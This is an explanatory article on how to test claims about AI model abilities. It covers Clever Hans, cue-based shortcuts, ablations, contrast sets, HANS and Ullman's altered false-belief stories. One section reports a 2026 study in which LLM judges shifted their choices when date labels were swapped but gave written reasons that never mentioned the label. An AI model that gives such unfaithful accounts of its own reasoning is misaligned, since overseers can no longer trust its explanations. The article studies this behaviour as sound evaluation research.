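# Testing a claimed model capability with counterexamples, constructed inputs and edited text

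## What a capability claim says and how it can be tested

A capability claim is a statement that an AI model can do something, such as translate a contract or judge whether an email is urgent. The usual evidence is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. A model may score highly because it did the task, because it reacted to a word that tends to appear alongside the right answer, or because it had met the questions during training. These explanations are especially hard to tell apart for large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because they learn from so much text that outsiders can seldom find out what was in it. Many of the methods for telling them apart come from psychology, where the standard example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' unintended cues.

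### Clever Hans

In 1904 von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, showed visitors a horse named Hans that appeared to add, read, know the calendar and recognise musical notes. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, even when strangers asked them and von Osten was away. In September a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, found no deliberate trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran experiments on Hans that October and November.

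Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, the English translation of his report, began by varying whether the questioner knew the answer. When Hans was shown number cards that nobody present could see, he tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner knew the number, he was right in 98% of 42 trials. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that no person knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the total. These results ruled out reading and arithmetic, because Hans needed a person who knew the answer, but they did not show how the answer reached him. Von Osten believed that the horse's hearing was keen enough to catch a question spoken only inwardly.

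Pfungst varied whether Hans could see the questioner. He put large blinders on the horse and had the questioner stand where Hans could hear him but not see him. Hans was right in 6% of 35 such trials, and in 89% of 56 trials in which the questioner stepped into view. Hans wore the blinders and could hear the questioner in both conditions, so neither discomfort nor trouble hearing explains the failures.

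An earlier test with smaller blinders shows how an incomplete control can make a false claim look true. Hans could sometimes peer round the edge, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had seen anyone. Hans was right in 72% of those. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which brings the success rate for that category to about 53% and makes it look as though the horse did not need to see.

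Pfungst eventually noticed that questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, then gave a tiny, involuntary upward jerk of the head when the count was right. Hans did just as well when the questioner had turned his back, so the signal did not come from the face. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this sort had the same result. This is probably the most convincing part of the work, because Hans gave the particular wrong answer that the head-movement account predicted.

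The head jerk was a cue, a feature of the input that correlates with the right answer in a test but isn't what the task is about. Getting answers right by relying on cues is a shortcut. A rival explanation accounts for the good results without assuming the claimed ability, in this case by proposing that Hans watches heads.

### The four parts of a claim

"Hans can add" is too vague to test until someone specifies the task, the range of inputs, the conditions, and the rate of success. Hans's success depended entirely on the conditions. He was right more than nine times in ten when he could see a questioner who knew the sum, and he failed otherwise. For a language model, the conditions include the wording of the prompt (the instructions and question that the model receives), the tools it may use, and whether it may write out its reasoning before answering.

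*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on carrying capabilities over from one model to another, puts nearly the same thing in a formula. A model M has a capability if

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ

where m is a measure of success at the task, q is a query drawn from a stated range, p is a prompt drawn from a stated set, E is the average over both, and τ is a baseline that the model has to beat clearly. The definition adds that the score must survive small changes of wording. An average can still hide a good deal. A model that gets 90% of emails right may be wrong on every email that contains a negation, if those make up a tenth of the set.

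A counterexample is an input within the claimed range on which the model fails, and its effect on a claim depends on the success rate claimed. One counterexample refutes "always" but not "at least 90% of the time", since a model with exactly a 90% success rate has a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65%, of failing at least once on ten randomly drawn questions. A long list of failures doesn't refute the 90% claim either if someone searched for them, because such a model would fail on around 1,000 of 10,000 inputs. Better evidence against a "usually" claim is a high failure rate on inputs drawn fairly from the range, or a recognisable kind of input on which the model nearly always fails. In the latter case, the claim may still hold for a smaller range. For some harmful capabilities, however, a single success is already a cause for concern.

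A single apparent failure may not be a failure at the task. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that the model's output may vary randomly between runs, the question may be ambiguous, or the software that extracts the answer may misread it. The paper therefore counts only a stable pattern across groups of similar items as a capability.

### An invented example: urgent emails

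In an example with invented numbers, a model sorts 1,000 emails, half of them urgent, and gets 90% right. The claim is that the model can judge urgency, and the rival explanation is that it reacts to the word "today", which occurs in 450 of the 500 urgent emails and 50 of the 500 others. A rule that marks an email as urgent whenever it contains "today" would get 450 emails right in each group, which is also 90%. If we assume that a model that really judges urgency makes its errors evenly, whatever words the emails contain, both explanations fit the original score, and testing the model on edited emails can distinguish them.

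| Test | Emails scored | If the model judges urgency | If it reacts to "today" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | all 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| Delete "today" everywhere | all 1,000 | 90% | 50% |
| Add "today" to non-urgent emails | the 500 non-urgent | 90% | 0% |
| Reverse the meaning, keep the word | the 450 urgent ones with "today" | 90% | 0% |
| Show only the word, or a blank if it is absent | all 1,000 | 50% | 90% |

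Deleting "today" is an ablation, a test that removes or masks one part of the input to see how much the result depends on it. The "today" rule now marks nothing as urgent, so it gets the 500 non-urgent emails right and the rest wrong. The deletion is also supposed to be a meaning-preserving edit, one that leaves the right answer unchanged. "The payment server is down, please restart it today" is just as urgent without its last word, but "Can you send me the form today?" may become less urgent. Unless someone checks the edited emails and relabels or drops the doubtful ones, a model that understands the emails will lose points too.

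Adding the word to a harmless email ("The canteen had soup today") is also a meaning-preserving edit. Reversing an email's sense is a meaning-changing edit, a small change that makes a different answer correct, as in "The server is not down, no need to restart it today". The edited emails in both tests are synthetic probes, inputs built so that the claimed ability and a rival explanation predict different answers. Pfungst's test with the fourteen taps was a probe of the same kind.

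The reversed emails also reveal a rival explanation that nobody had listed. A model might react to words for trouble, like "down" or "broken", and ignore "today". It would pass the deletion and addition tests but mark the repaired server as urgent. Passing a test rules out only those explanations under which the model would have failed it.

Showing only the word gives a partial-input baseline, the score reached when the part of the input needed to solve the task without a shortcut is withheld. This row needs more caution than the others because the 50% applies to a model that relies on the email's content and gives the same answer every time when there is none. A competent reader who sees only "today" might sensibly guess "urgent" and score 90%. A high partial-input score therefore shows that the test set can reward a shortcut, but it does not prove that a given model uses it when the whole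 email is available.

Actual results tend to fall in between. A score of 70% after deletion would be equally consistent with a model that reads half the emails properly and takes the shortcut on the rest, and with one that reads them all but needs the word to decide close cases. How large a drop must be to mean anything is a statistical question, which comes up with school mathematics problems.

In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) deleted more and more of the text of 50 exercises from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, and ran the resulting programs against the original tests. After the heaviest deletions, three models still passed in about 85% of cases, roughly their normal rate. Masking the descriptive name of the function to be written lowered the median to 65%, so much of the result depended on that name. In a separate test, they reversed a key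 word, such as "max" to "min", and 46% of the programs still passed the original tests, meaning they solved the old problem. The study is a small preprint, and its account of the deletions is inconsistent. According to the abstract, 90% of the prompt was lost, but removing a tenth of the remaining words ten times leaves about 35% of the original words.

Controls can also be flawed. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who thinks AI researchers run too few of them, gives an example from infant psychology in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a 2025 keynote. In a 2007 study, babies reached for a puppet that had pushed a climber up a hill rather than one that had pushed it down, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer helpers. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top. They put the bounce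 in the helping scene, the hindering scene or both, and found that the babies' choices depended on which scenes included it. This was a crossed design, which independently varies two features that usually occur together. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that the new scenes might have obscured what the climber was trying to do. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

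### Real and robust abilities

An ability is real if the right answers come from doing the task, and robust if it persists when details irrelevant to the task change. An ability can be real without being robust, as when a student understands long division but panics at an unfamiliar layout.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used a puzzle that gives Alice N brothers and M sisters and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers varied only the numbers, keeping them at seven or below. A 2023 version of GPT-4 answered one variant correctly almost every time and another almost never. To check whether the models had trouble parsing numbers or family words, the researchers also asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many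 siblings Alice has. The models' accuracy on these questions did not swing in this way.

So GPT-4 had no robust ability to solve this puzzle. It is harder to say whether it had any real ability. It may have reasoned correctly through the version it got right and made mistakes in the others, or it may have reached the right number by a method that happened to work for that version. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer, such as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on average, but their results still fluctuated. All of these models are now old, so the figures are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a guide to current systems.

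The same researchers looked at contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the puzzle, and its score rose from zero to a strong result. The whole text of a leaked question can act as a cue, so deleting one telltale word may not expose the leak. Items written after the model's training are a better check, provided they do not resemble the old ones too closely, because a model can also piece together an answer from similar questions it has seen.

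### What a failure leaves open

A failure does not prove that an ability is absent. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows the distinction between competence and performance from linguistics and psychology. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in puppet shows they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. This suggests that they do expect things to fall, and that poor control of their hands hides this knowledge.

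Chimpanzees who grow up around English speakers do not learn to speak, but the shape of their vocal tract might be the whole reason. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because signing doesn't require a vocal tract, his failure is much stronger evidence against a capacity for language than a failure to speak.

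Machines, too, can be held back by the conditions of a test. Some image classifiers label patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", which seems less absurd given that they must pick from a fixed list of labels. When Firestone and a colleague gave people the same images and a few of those labels to choose from, the people agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict. But nine networks of a similar kind stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, even though they had the same two answers to choose from as people did.

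An auxiliary demand is a skill that a test requires in addition to the ability it is meant to measure. The dispute over letter-string analogies is about one such demand. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, measures such effects directly by scoring a task three times: as it stands, with correct results supplied for the earlier steps, and with false results supplied. If the score rises when the model is given the correct intermediate results, part of the original failure lay in those steps. The method covers only the steps the researchers thought to list.

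The distinction can become an excuse, since a defender can always suggest another obstacle. It seems fair to ask the defender to name the obstacle and show the model succeeding without it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* makes much the same distinction between latent capabilities, which better prompting or steering can bring out, and absent ones, which need further training.

### What it is to have a capability

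An old idea in philosophy is that a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. The conditional analysis of model abilities adapts this idea to AI. It starts from the view that a model can do a task if it does so reliably under some conditions. This view allows for abilities that appear only with better prompts, but it also counts coincidental successes as abilities. For example, if a model is told to reply "57" to everything and is then asked for 23 + 34, its reply is correct but isn't evidence that it can add.

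Under the conditional analysis, therefore, a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, its output is reliably correct whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. "Directed at the task" stands in for trying, and does not require the model to have intentions. An evaluator can check for it with the two kinds of edit. The answer to an addition problem should change if 23 is changed to 24, but not if "+" is replaced with "plus". The evaluator discards the answers that fail this check and calculates the success rate on the rest, so that lucky successes and failures at some other task don't affect the result.

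The account has three weaknesses. If the check excludes most answers, the success rate is based on a narrow set that may be unrepresentative. For tasks such as translation, nearly every change to the input is relevant, so little can be held constant. Behavioural checks also cannot distinguish between two explanations that predict the same answer to every possible input, though examining the model's internal workings may help.

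By this standard, the invented email model that reacts to the word "today" cannot judge urgency, despite scoring 90%. Under the same analysis, a model can still have a narrower ability that holds only in a particular setting. If every urgent email in an office contained "today" and no other email did, it would be fair to say that the model could sort that office's mail.

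## Judging whether one sentence follows from another

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers argued about whether language models could tell when one sentence follows from another, and they developed many of the tests reused in later disputes. The models from those years are long out of date, so this section is mostly historical.

### The task and the claim

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. "Entailment" means the hypothesis must be true if the premise is, "contradiction" means it can't be, and "neutral" means it might be. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" is entailed, "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral.

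The two largest collections of such pairs were SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference), with about 550,000 pairs, and MultiNLI, with about 425,000 from more varied sources. For both, researchers paid online workers to read premises and write a hypothesis for each label. By 2018, the best system labelled 89% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, and some researchers thought this result was very important. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) cites one who had written that solving the task perfectly would take human-level understanding of language. The capability claim was that models had learned to reason about what sentences mean.

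### Classifiers that never see the premise

The right label depends on both sentences, so a classifier given only the hypothesis should do little better than a blind guess, which is right about a third of the time. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using single words and pairs of neighbouring words as features. Its accuracy on SNLI was 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets, its accuracy was 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label. Poliak and colleagues reached 69.0% on SNLI with a hypothesis-only neural network. These are partial-input baselines. Researchers use a similar approach when they remove parts of a long prompt to study how models predict people's choices in psychology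 experiments.

The cues came from the workers' habits. To write an entailed sentence quickly, they replaced a specific word with a general one ("dog" with "animal") or an exact number with "some" or "at least". They made neutral sentences by adding a purpose or a detail that the premise left open, such as "tall" or "sad". For contradictions they often used a negation or described somebody as sleeping, which rules out nearly any activity in a photo caption. All 52 occurrences of "Nobody" that Poliak and colleagues counted were in contradictions. "Cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the premises describe dogs. The example with the two dogs comes from the workers' instructions. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that it primed the workers, because "animals", "outdoors" and added purposes all became cues.

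A classifier can have legitimate reasons for succeeding without the premise. Poliak and colleagues tested theirs on ten datasets, and on six it clearly did better than always guessing the most common label. On one of these six it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published system that saw both sentences. The hypotheses in that dataset include "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are can judge without a premise. Doing so takes knowledge about the world rather than inference from one sentence to another. In another dataset, software had swapped words automatically, and many of the false hypotheses were ungrammatical. Telling these cases apart requires looking at which items the classifier gets right, as well as its score.

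A model given the full input might not use these cues, just as it might not use "today" in the invented emails. So Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into "easy" ones, which their classifier had labelled correctly without the premise, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three models given the full input got 93.4% of the easy SNLI items right and 72.7% of the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. But a model that relied on exactly the same cues and nothing else would have got every hard item wrong, because the cues pointed to the wrong label on those items, so the models must have been using the premise a good deal. The gap of about 20 points is consistent with some reliance on the cues, although the hard items may also be harder for other reasons.

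Deleting the easy items doesn't solve the problem. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word appears only in neutral and entailed sentences and becomes a cue for those labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing each cue across the labels instead.

### HANS

A baseline given only the hypothesis can't detect a shortcut that relies on comparing it with the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the rest, so a model could do well by checking for shared words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set for three such shortcuts.

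| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap: accept anything built from the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence: accept any unbroken run of the premise's words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent: accept any complete phrase or clause in the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

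Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage these shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that fit the lexical overlap rule and only 261 that break it. In about half of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could label them correctly with a second shortcut.

The researchers wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. The shortcut gives the right answer in half of the templates and the wrong one in the rest. They chose nouns and verbs that go together plausibly, avoiding sentences like "The book read the student", which a model could reject just for being odd. Where a template depended on a verb's grammar, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training set in each of the constructions needed, so a failure is less likely to be due to unfamiliar vocabulary.

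They tested four models trained on MultiNLI. The strongest was BERT, a 2018 language model trained first on a large body of general text and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples of a particular task. BERT got about 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS, it was nearly always right when the shortcut gave the right answer. When the shortcut gave the wrong one, it averaged about 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents, where guessing would get 50%. Scores so far below chance are more informative than scores at chance because, like Hans's fourteen taps, they reflect the particular wrong answer that the shortcut gives.

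However, the three shortcuts only roughly describe what BERT was doing. It never rejected the inference from "The judge called the lawyer" to "The lawyer called the judge", but it correctly rejected about half of the conclusions taken from clauses that began with words like "if".

Human scores help show whether the items were too difficult or badly labelled. Online workers got 76% of a sample right, well below the 92% that people from the same pool had scored on MultiNLI, and three linguists got 97%. The workers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so their mistakes don't look like the models'.

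A common reply to HANS is that the models only lacked suitable examples, since fine-tuning on some new items restores the scores. McCoy and colleagues tested this by adding 30,000 new pairs, built from the same templates, to the training set, which increased its size by about 8%. BERT then did very well on HANS, with no loss on MultiNLI. To find out whether it had merely memorised the templates, the researchers withheld some of them from training. BERT handled some of the withheld types, such as sentences beginning with "certainly" or "probably", but it got 0% on passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis. The added passives it had seen were all cases of non-entailment, so it had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one, treating the passive as a sign of non-entailment.

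The retraining is good evidence that BERT's design was not the main obstacle. It doesn't support the original claim, which was about models trained on the usual data, and those models failed.

### An argument test and its mirror image

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) examined a test in which a model reads a claim and a reason, then chooses which of two further statements makes the reason support the claim. The correct statement is called the warrant. The other statement, combined with the same reason, supports the opposite of the claim. BERT's best score in 20 runs was 77%, only three points below the average for people without training in the task. Its median score was 71.2%.

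Niven and Kao found that the word "not" was a cue. They measured a cue in two ways. Its coverage, ξ, is the share of items in which the word appears in one of the two statements but not the other. Its productivity, π, is the share of those items in which the statement with the word is the right one. If a model follows the cue where it applies and guesses elsewhere, we can expect it to score

ξπ + (1 − ξ)/2

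For "not", ξ is 0.64 and π is 0.61 over the whole dataset, which gives an accuracy of about 57%. On only the test items, ξ is 0.77 and π is 0.52, which gives less than 52%. So "not" alone can't explain a score of 77%. Other cues included "is", "do", "are" and phrases such as "will not".

Given only the two statements, without the claim or the reason, BERT still reached 71.2% in its best run. Adding the reason raised the best score by about four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains to the 71.2% and say that this accounts for the whole 77%. Their reasoning is weak because the figures are the best results from separate sets of runs, and the gains need not be additive. The median scores fell when either the reason or the claim was added.

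Their second test is much better. It uses the way each item was written. Negating the claim makes the wrong statement right, as in this slightly reworded item from the dataset.

| | Original | Mirrored copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly | Google is a harmful monopoly |
| Reason | Nobody is forced to use Google | Nobody is forced to use Google |
| Right statement | Other search engines do not send people to Google | All other search engines send people to Google |
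| Wrong statement | All other search engines send people to Google | Other search engines do not send people to Google |

Suppose a model picks whichever statement contains "not". It gets the original right and the copy wrong. Any rule that uses only the two statements, however complicated, picks the same one both times. Because the right answer has changed, the rule scores exactly 50% over the pair. Mirroring therefore cancels every cue in the statements, including cues that nobody has found.

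BERT's best score on the mirrored set was 53%, and its median was about 50%. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension, which seems about right for BERT as they had trained it. But when they trained it on mirrored data, it scored above chance again. They attribute this to patterns it had picked up between the words in the claims and the words in the statements. Mirroring doesn't cancel such a cue unless the patterns in the training and test sets differ.

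### Rewriting test items by hand

Few datasets can be mirrored by negating one sentence, but people can edit the items by hand. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) propose that a dataset's creators write small variations on its test items, usually with a different right answer. An item's variations form its contrast set. For example, one item has a true caption for a photograph of two chow dogs face to face. Changing "dogs" to "cats" or "two" to "three" makes the caption false.

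The editors first list the abilities the dataset is supposed to test, then make edits that target each one. They keep the edits small so that any cues in the original wording remain after the right answer changes. They work without looking at a model's answers, since otherwise they would collect mistakes peculiar to one model. Most edits took one to three minutes.

Gardner and colleagues did this for ten datasets, not including SNLI and MultiNLI, and tested a strong model on each. Scores fell by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. They also measured consistency, the share of groups in which the model gets the original and all its variations right. On the captions, the model's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 61.1%, and its consistency was only 30.1%. Some of the researchers took four of the tests themselves, on items that others had edited. Their scores fell by less than seven points on each test, and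 by only 0.4 points on film reviews, so the edited items were not much harder for people.

As with the email tests, a high score on contrast sets doesn't prove that a model has the ability. Gardner and colleagues say contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", because nobody can write every possible variation.

*Adversarial NLI* (2019) took the opposite approach and used models in collecting its items. In its second round, the model RoBERTa got 43.3% right when trained on the new items, and a version given only the hypotheses got 42.6%. Because the full model did hardly better than this partial-input baseline, the baseline's low score doesn't show that the full model was reasoning. The items may just have been too hard for both.

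Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to do the editing. The workers had to make a different label correct, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Given the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", one worker changed the hypothesis "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field". For SNLI, other workers then checked the new labels, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data.

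Some workers did the mirroring by hand, revising the premise and leaving the hypothesis alone. Counting the original pair, each hypothesis then appears once with each of the three labels, so a rule that uses only the hypothesis gets exactly one in three right. The accuracy of a BERT model trained on ordinary SNLI pairs fell by more than 30 points on the pairs with revised premises.

They did the same with film reviews, asking workers to turn good reviews into bad ones and the reverse. A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of originals correctly, but only 55.7% of revised reviews. When trained on the revised reviews instead, it got 89.1% of revised reviews and 62.5% of originals right. The second result suggests that revised text also contains cues, from the editors' own habits. Training on both gave 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on revised reviews. BERT's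 scores dropped less than the small network's, so the size of a drop depends on the model as well as on the edits.

Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), organised tests like these into a method called CheckList, which borrows from software testing. The tester lists abilities, such as handling negation or recognising names, and writes up to three kinds of test for each. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple new items with known answers. An invariance test makes edits that don't change the right answer, such as changing a city's name in a review, and checks that the model's answer stays the same. A directional expectation test makes an edit that should change the answer in a known way.

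The last two kinds of test don't require the right answer to the original item, so testers can run them on large amounts of unlabelled text. But a model that calls every review positive would pass every invariance test that changes city names, so invariance tests are useful only alongside tests in which the answer has to change.

### Shortcuts in newer models

We can't predict how a current chatbot would do on HANS from BERT's 2019 scores, because researchers fine-tuned BERT on a single dataset, while people usually give a chatbot the task as an instruction. A high score from a chatbot would also be weak evidence that it can judge whether one sentence follows from another, since the HANS sentences and the code that generates them have been public since 2019 and may have been in its training data. More recent studies have looked for shortcuts in other places.

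Test items written by language models need a partial-input baseline, just as items written by human workers do. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the premise-blind test on inference data generated by three models. A BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI's own test items and 88% on items written by GPT-4. So GPT-4's sentences contained much the same cues as the human workers' sentences, apparently in a stronger form.

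Shortcuts can also affect scoring, since many evaluations now use a language model to judge which of two answers is better. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) added false labels to pairs of answers, for example dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the answers. They tested six judges on 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts, and checked whether the judges' written reasons mentioned the label.

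Swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o chose the first factual answer by 30 percentage points, with a net shift towards the newer label, and the date never appeared in its reasons. For Claude 3 Haiku judging creative writing, the change was 71 points, and the date again never appeared. On factual questions, the date appeared in about half of the reasons given by Gemma 3 and Qwen3, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. Shifts in opposite directions cancel in these net figures, so the judges may have changed their choices on more pairs than the figures suggest.

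It is debatable whether the labels are irrelevant. A recent explanation of a scientific question might well be more accurate than one from 1950, and a sensible person with little else to go on might prefer it. This argument is much weaker for a short story. The judges were also older models, and 100 pairs is a small sample. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on a judge's explanation when checking for shortcuts. Swapping the labels is easy and tests the behaviour directly.

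If a shortcut is known, it may be possible to remove its effect without retraining the model. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, use counterfactual edits for this. Their example is a model that guesses people's occupations from short biographies and is influenced by gender. A second model rewrites each biography once for each gender, changing names and pronouns but nothing about the job. The first model then judges every version, and the method averages its answers:

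f(x) = Σ wₛ · M(xₛ)

where xₛ is the biography x rewritten with gender s, M is the model's estimated probability that the person has the occupation, and wₛ is the weight given to that version. The weights add up to 1.

In an invented example, 80% of the surgeons in the training data are men and 80% of the people in other jobs are women. Under the paper's assumptions, a male name multiplies the model's odds that someone is a surgeon by 4, and a female name divides them by 4. If the job description alone justifies a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, the model gives the man odds of 36 to 1, about 97%, and the woman odds of 2.25 to 1, about 69%. Averaging the two probabilities with equal weights gives both people about 83%, which treats them alike but is lower than the correct 90%. Matton and colleagues prove that equal weights always preserve the correct ranking of biographies, even though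 the probabilities may be off.

They also try to correct the probabilities by weighting each version by the probability the language model assigns to its text. This gives the ideal answer only if those probabilities match the training data and the rewriting introduces no other differences, such as making one version clumsier. They check for signs that these assumptions have failed and, if they find any, return to equal weights. In tests on six language models and two sets of texts, the procedure did better than other methods that leave the model unchanged, and often came close to fine-tuning on balanced data.

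The method also measures how much the model relies on the shortcut by comparing its answers to the different versions. But a researcher has to identify the shortcut first. A researcher who had thought only of "not" could have used the method to remove that word's effect on BERT's answers in the argument test, and the other cues would still have affected them.

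## Predicting what a person falsely believes

In February 2023, Michal Kosinski of Stanford University suggested in a preprint that language models had begun to infer what people believe. Later that month, Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, made small changes to two of Kosinski's stories, and the best model gave wrong answers about the changed versions. Much of the debate since then has been about how much a few failures on hand-written examples can count against many successes.

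### The false-belief task

Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what other people believe, want and intend. The usual test for young children is the false-belief task, in which a character believes something that the child knows to be false. If the belief were true, the child could answer correctly by reporting what she herself knows, without thinking about the character.

In one form, the unexpected-contents task, a child sees that a crayon box holds sweets, then has to say what somebody who hasn't looked inside would expect to find. The right answer is crayons. Kosinski's written version has a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see into it, but she reads the label. A model then completes two sentences, one about what Sam finds when she opens the bag (popcorn) and one about what she believes is in it beforehand (chocolate).

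In the other form, the unexpected-transfer task, someone moves an object while another person is away. John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves. The correct prediction is that John will look in the basket when he comes home.

### Ullman's altered stories

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) used 20 stories of each kind. The classic stories were probably in the models' training data, so a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote new ones. Kosinski also ran each story with the two items swapped, so that a model that was merely more likely to output the word "chocolate" would fail. In an earlier version of the study, GPT-3-davinci-003 (November 2022) solved 90% of the tasks. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of training on language, which contains many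 descriptions of people with differing beliefs.

The model may instead have learned a pattern from similar stories. In this pattern, somebody who reads a misleading label believes it, and somebody who left the room looks for an object where they last saw it. The pattern gives the right answer for all of the original stories, including the swapped ones.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) wrote eight altered stories for which the script gives the wrong answer. He tested the same model, which he calls GPT-3.5. The percentages below are the probabilities the model assigned to its answer when completing a sentence about what the character believes.

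| Change to the story | Answer of a reader who tracks beliefs | Model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate (95%) |
| Sam cannot read | She can't tell | Chocolate (98%) |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and Sam believes her | Popcorn | Chocolate (97%) |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate (87%) |
| The cat's two containers, now a chest and a box, are transparent | Box | Chest (94%) |
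| The cat is on the basket, then on the box, instead of inside them | Box | Basket (97%) |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat to the box, and John believes him | Box | Basket (97%) |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Box | Basket (99%) |

The story about the friend is probably the best counterexample. It states almost outright what Sam believes, so it requires no inference about eyesight or plastic. The friend even tells Sam to ignore the label. Ullman thinks it simpler to conclude that irrelevant details sway the model than to suppose that Sam changes her mind when she reads the label.

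In the story where Sam cannot read, neither "chocolate" nor "popcorn" is right, because she has no reason to expect chocolate and can't see the popcorn. Ullman asks only that the model not answer "chocolate".

With the transparent bag, the model's answer depended on the question. After a sentence about Sam's delight at finding the bag, the model completed "She loves eating" correctly, preferring popcorn to chocolate by 58% to 36%. Ullman had first reported a failure here too, but later traced it to an accidental double space in his prompt. If a stray space can reverse an answer, a single result near 50% is weak evidence for or against the capability. Formatting is much less likely to explain the model's 95% for "chocolate" on the belief question.

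### When a few failures outweigh many successes

Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than the average score. He gives the example of a machine that has supposedly learned to multiply. If it answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should credit it with 99% success at multiplication, because it may have only memorised the small products.

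Whether he is right depends on how likely each result is under the two explanations. By Bayes' rule,

odds of the script after a result = odds before × P(result | script) / P(result | belief tracking)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model using the script and a model that tracks beliefs would each get 95% of ordinary stories right. A hundred successes on ordinary stories would then not change the odds that a given model uses the script rather than tracking beliefs. Suppose also that on the altered stories, the script gives the right answer 5% of the time and belief tracking 95%. One failure then multiplies the odds that the model uses the script by 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. Three independent failures multiply them by nearly 7,000, so on these numbers Ullman is right.

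Failing the altered story is weaker evidence if a model that tracks beliefs would often fail it for some other reason. If such a model missed the significance of transparent plastic 80% of the time, a failure would multiply the odds against belief tracking by only about 1.2. The multiplication example has the same weakness, since 213 × 261 is harder than 5 × 5 and plenty of people who know how to multiply would get it wrong without a pencil. Ullman's argument works only if the altered stories are about as easy as the originals.

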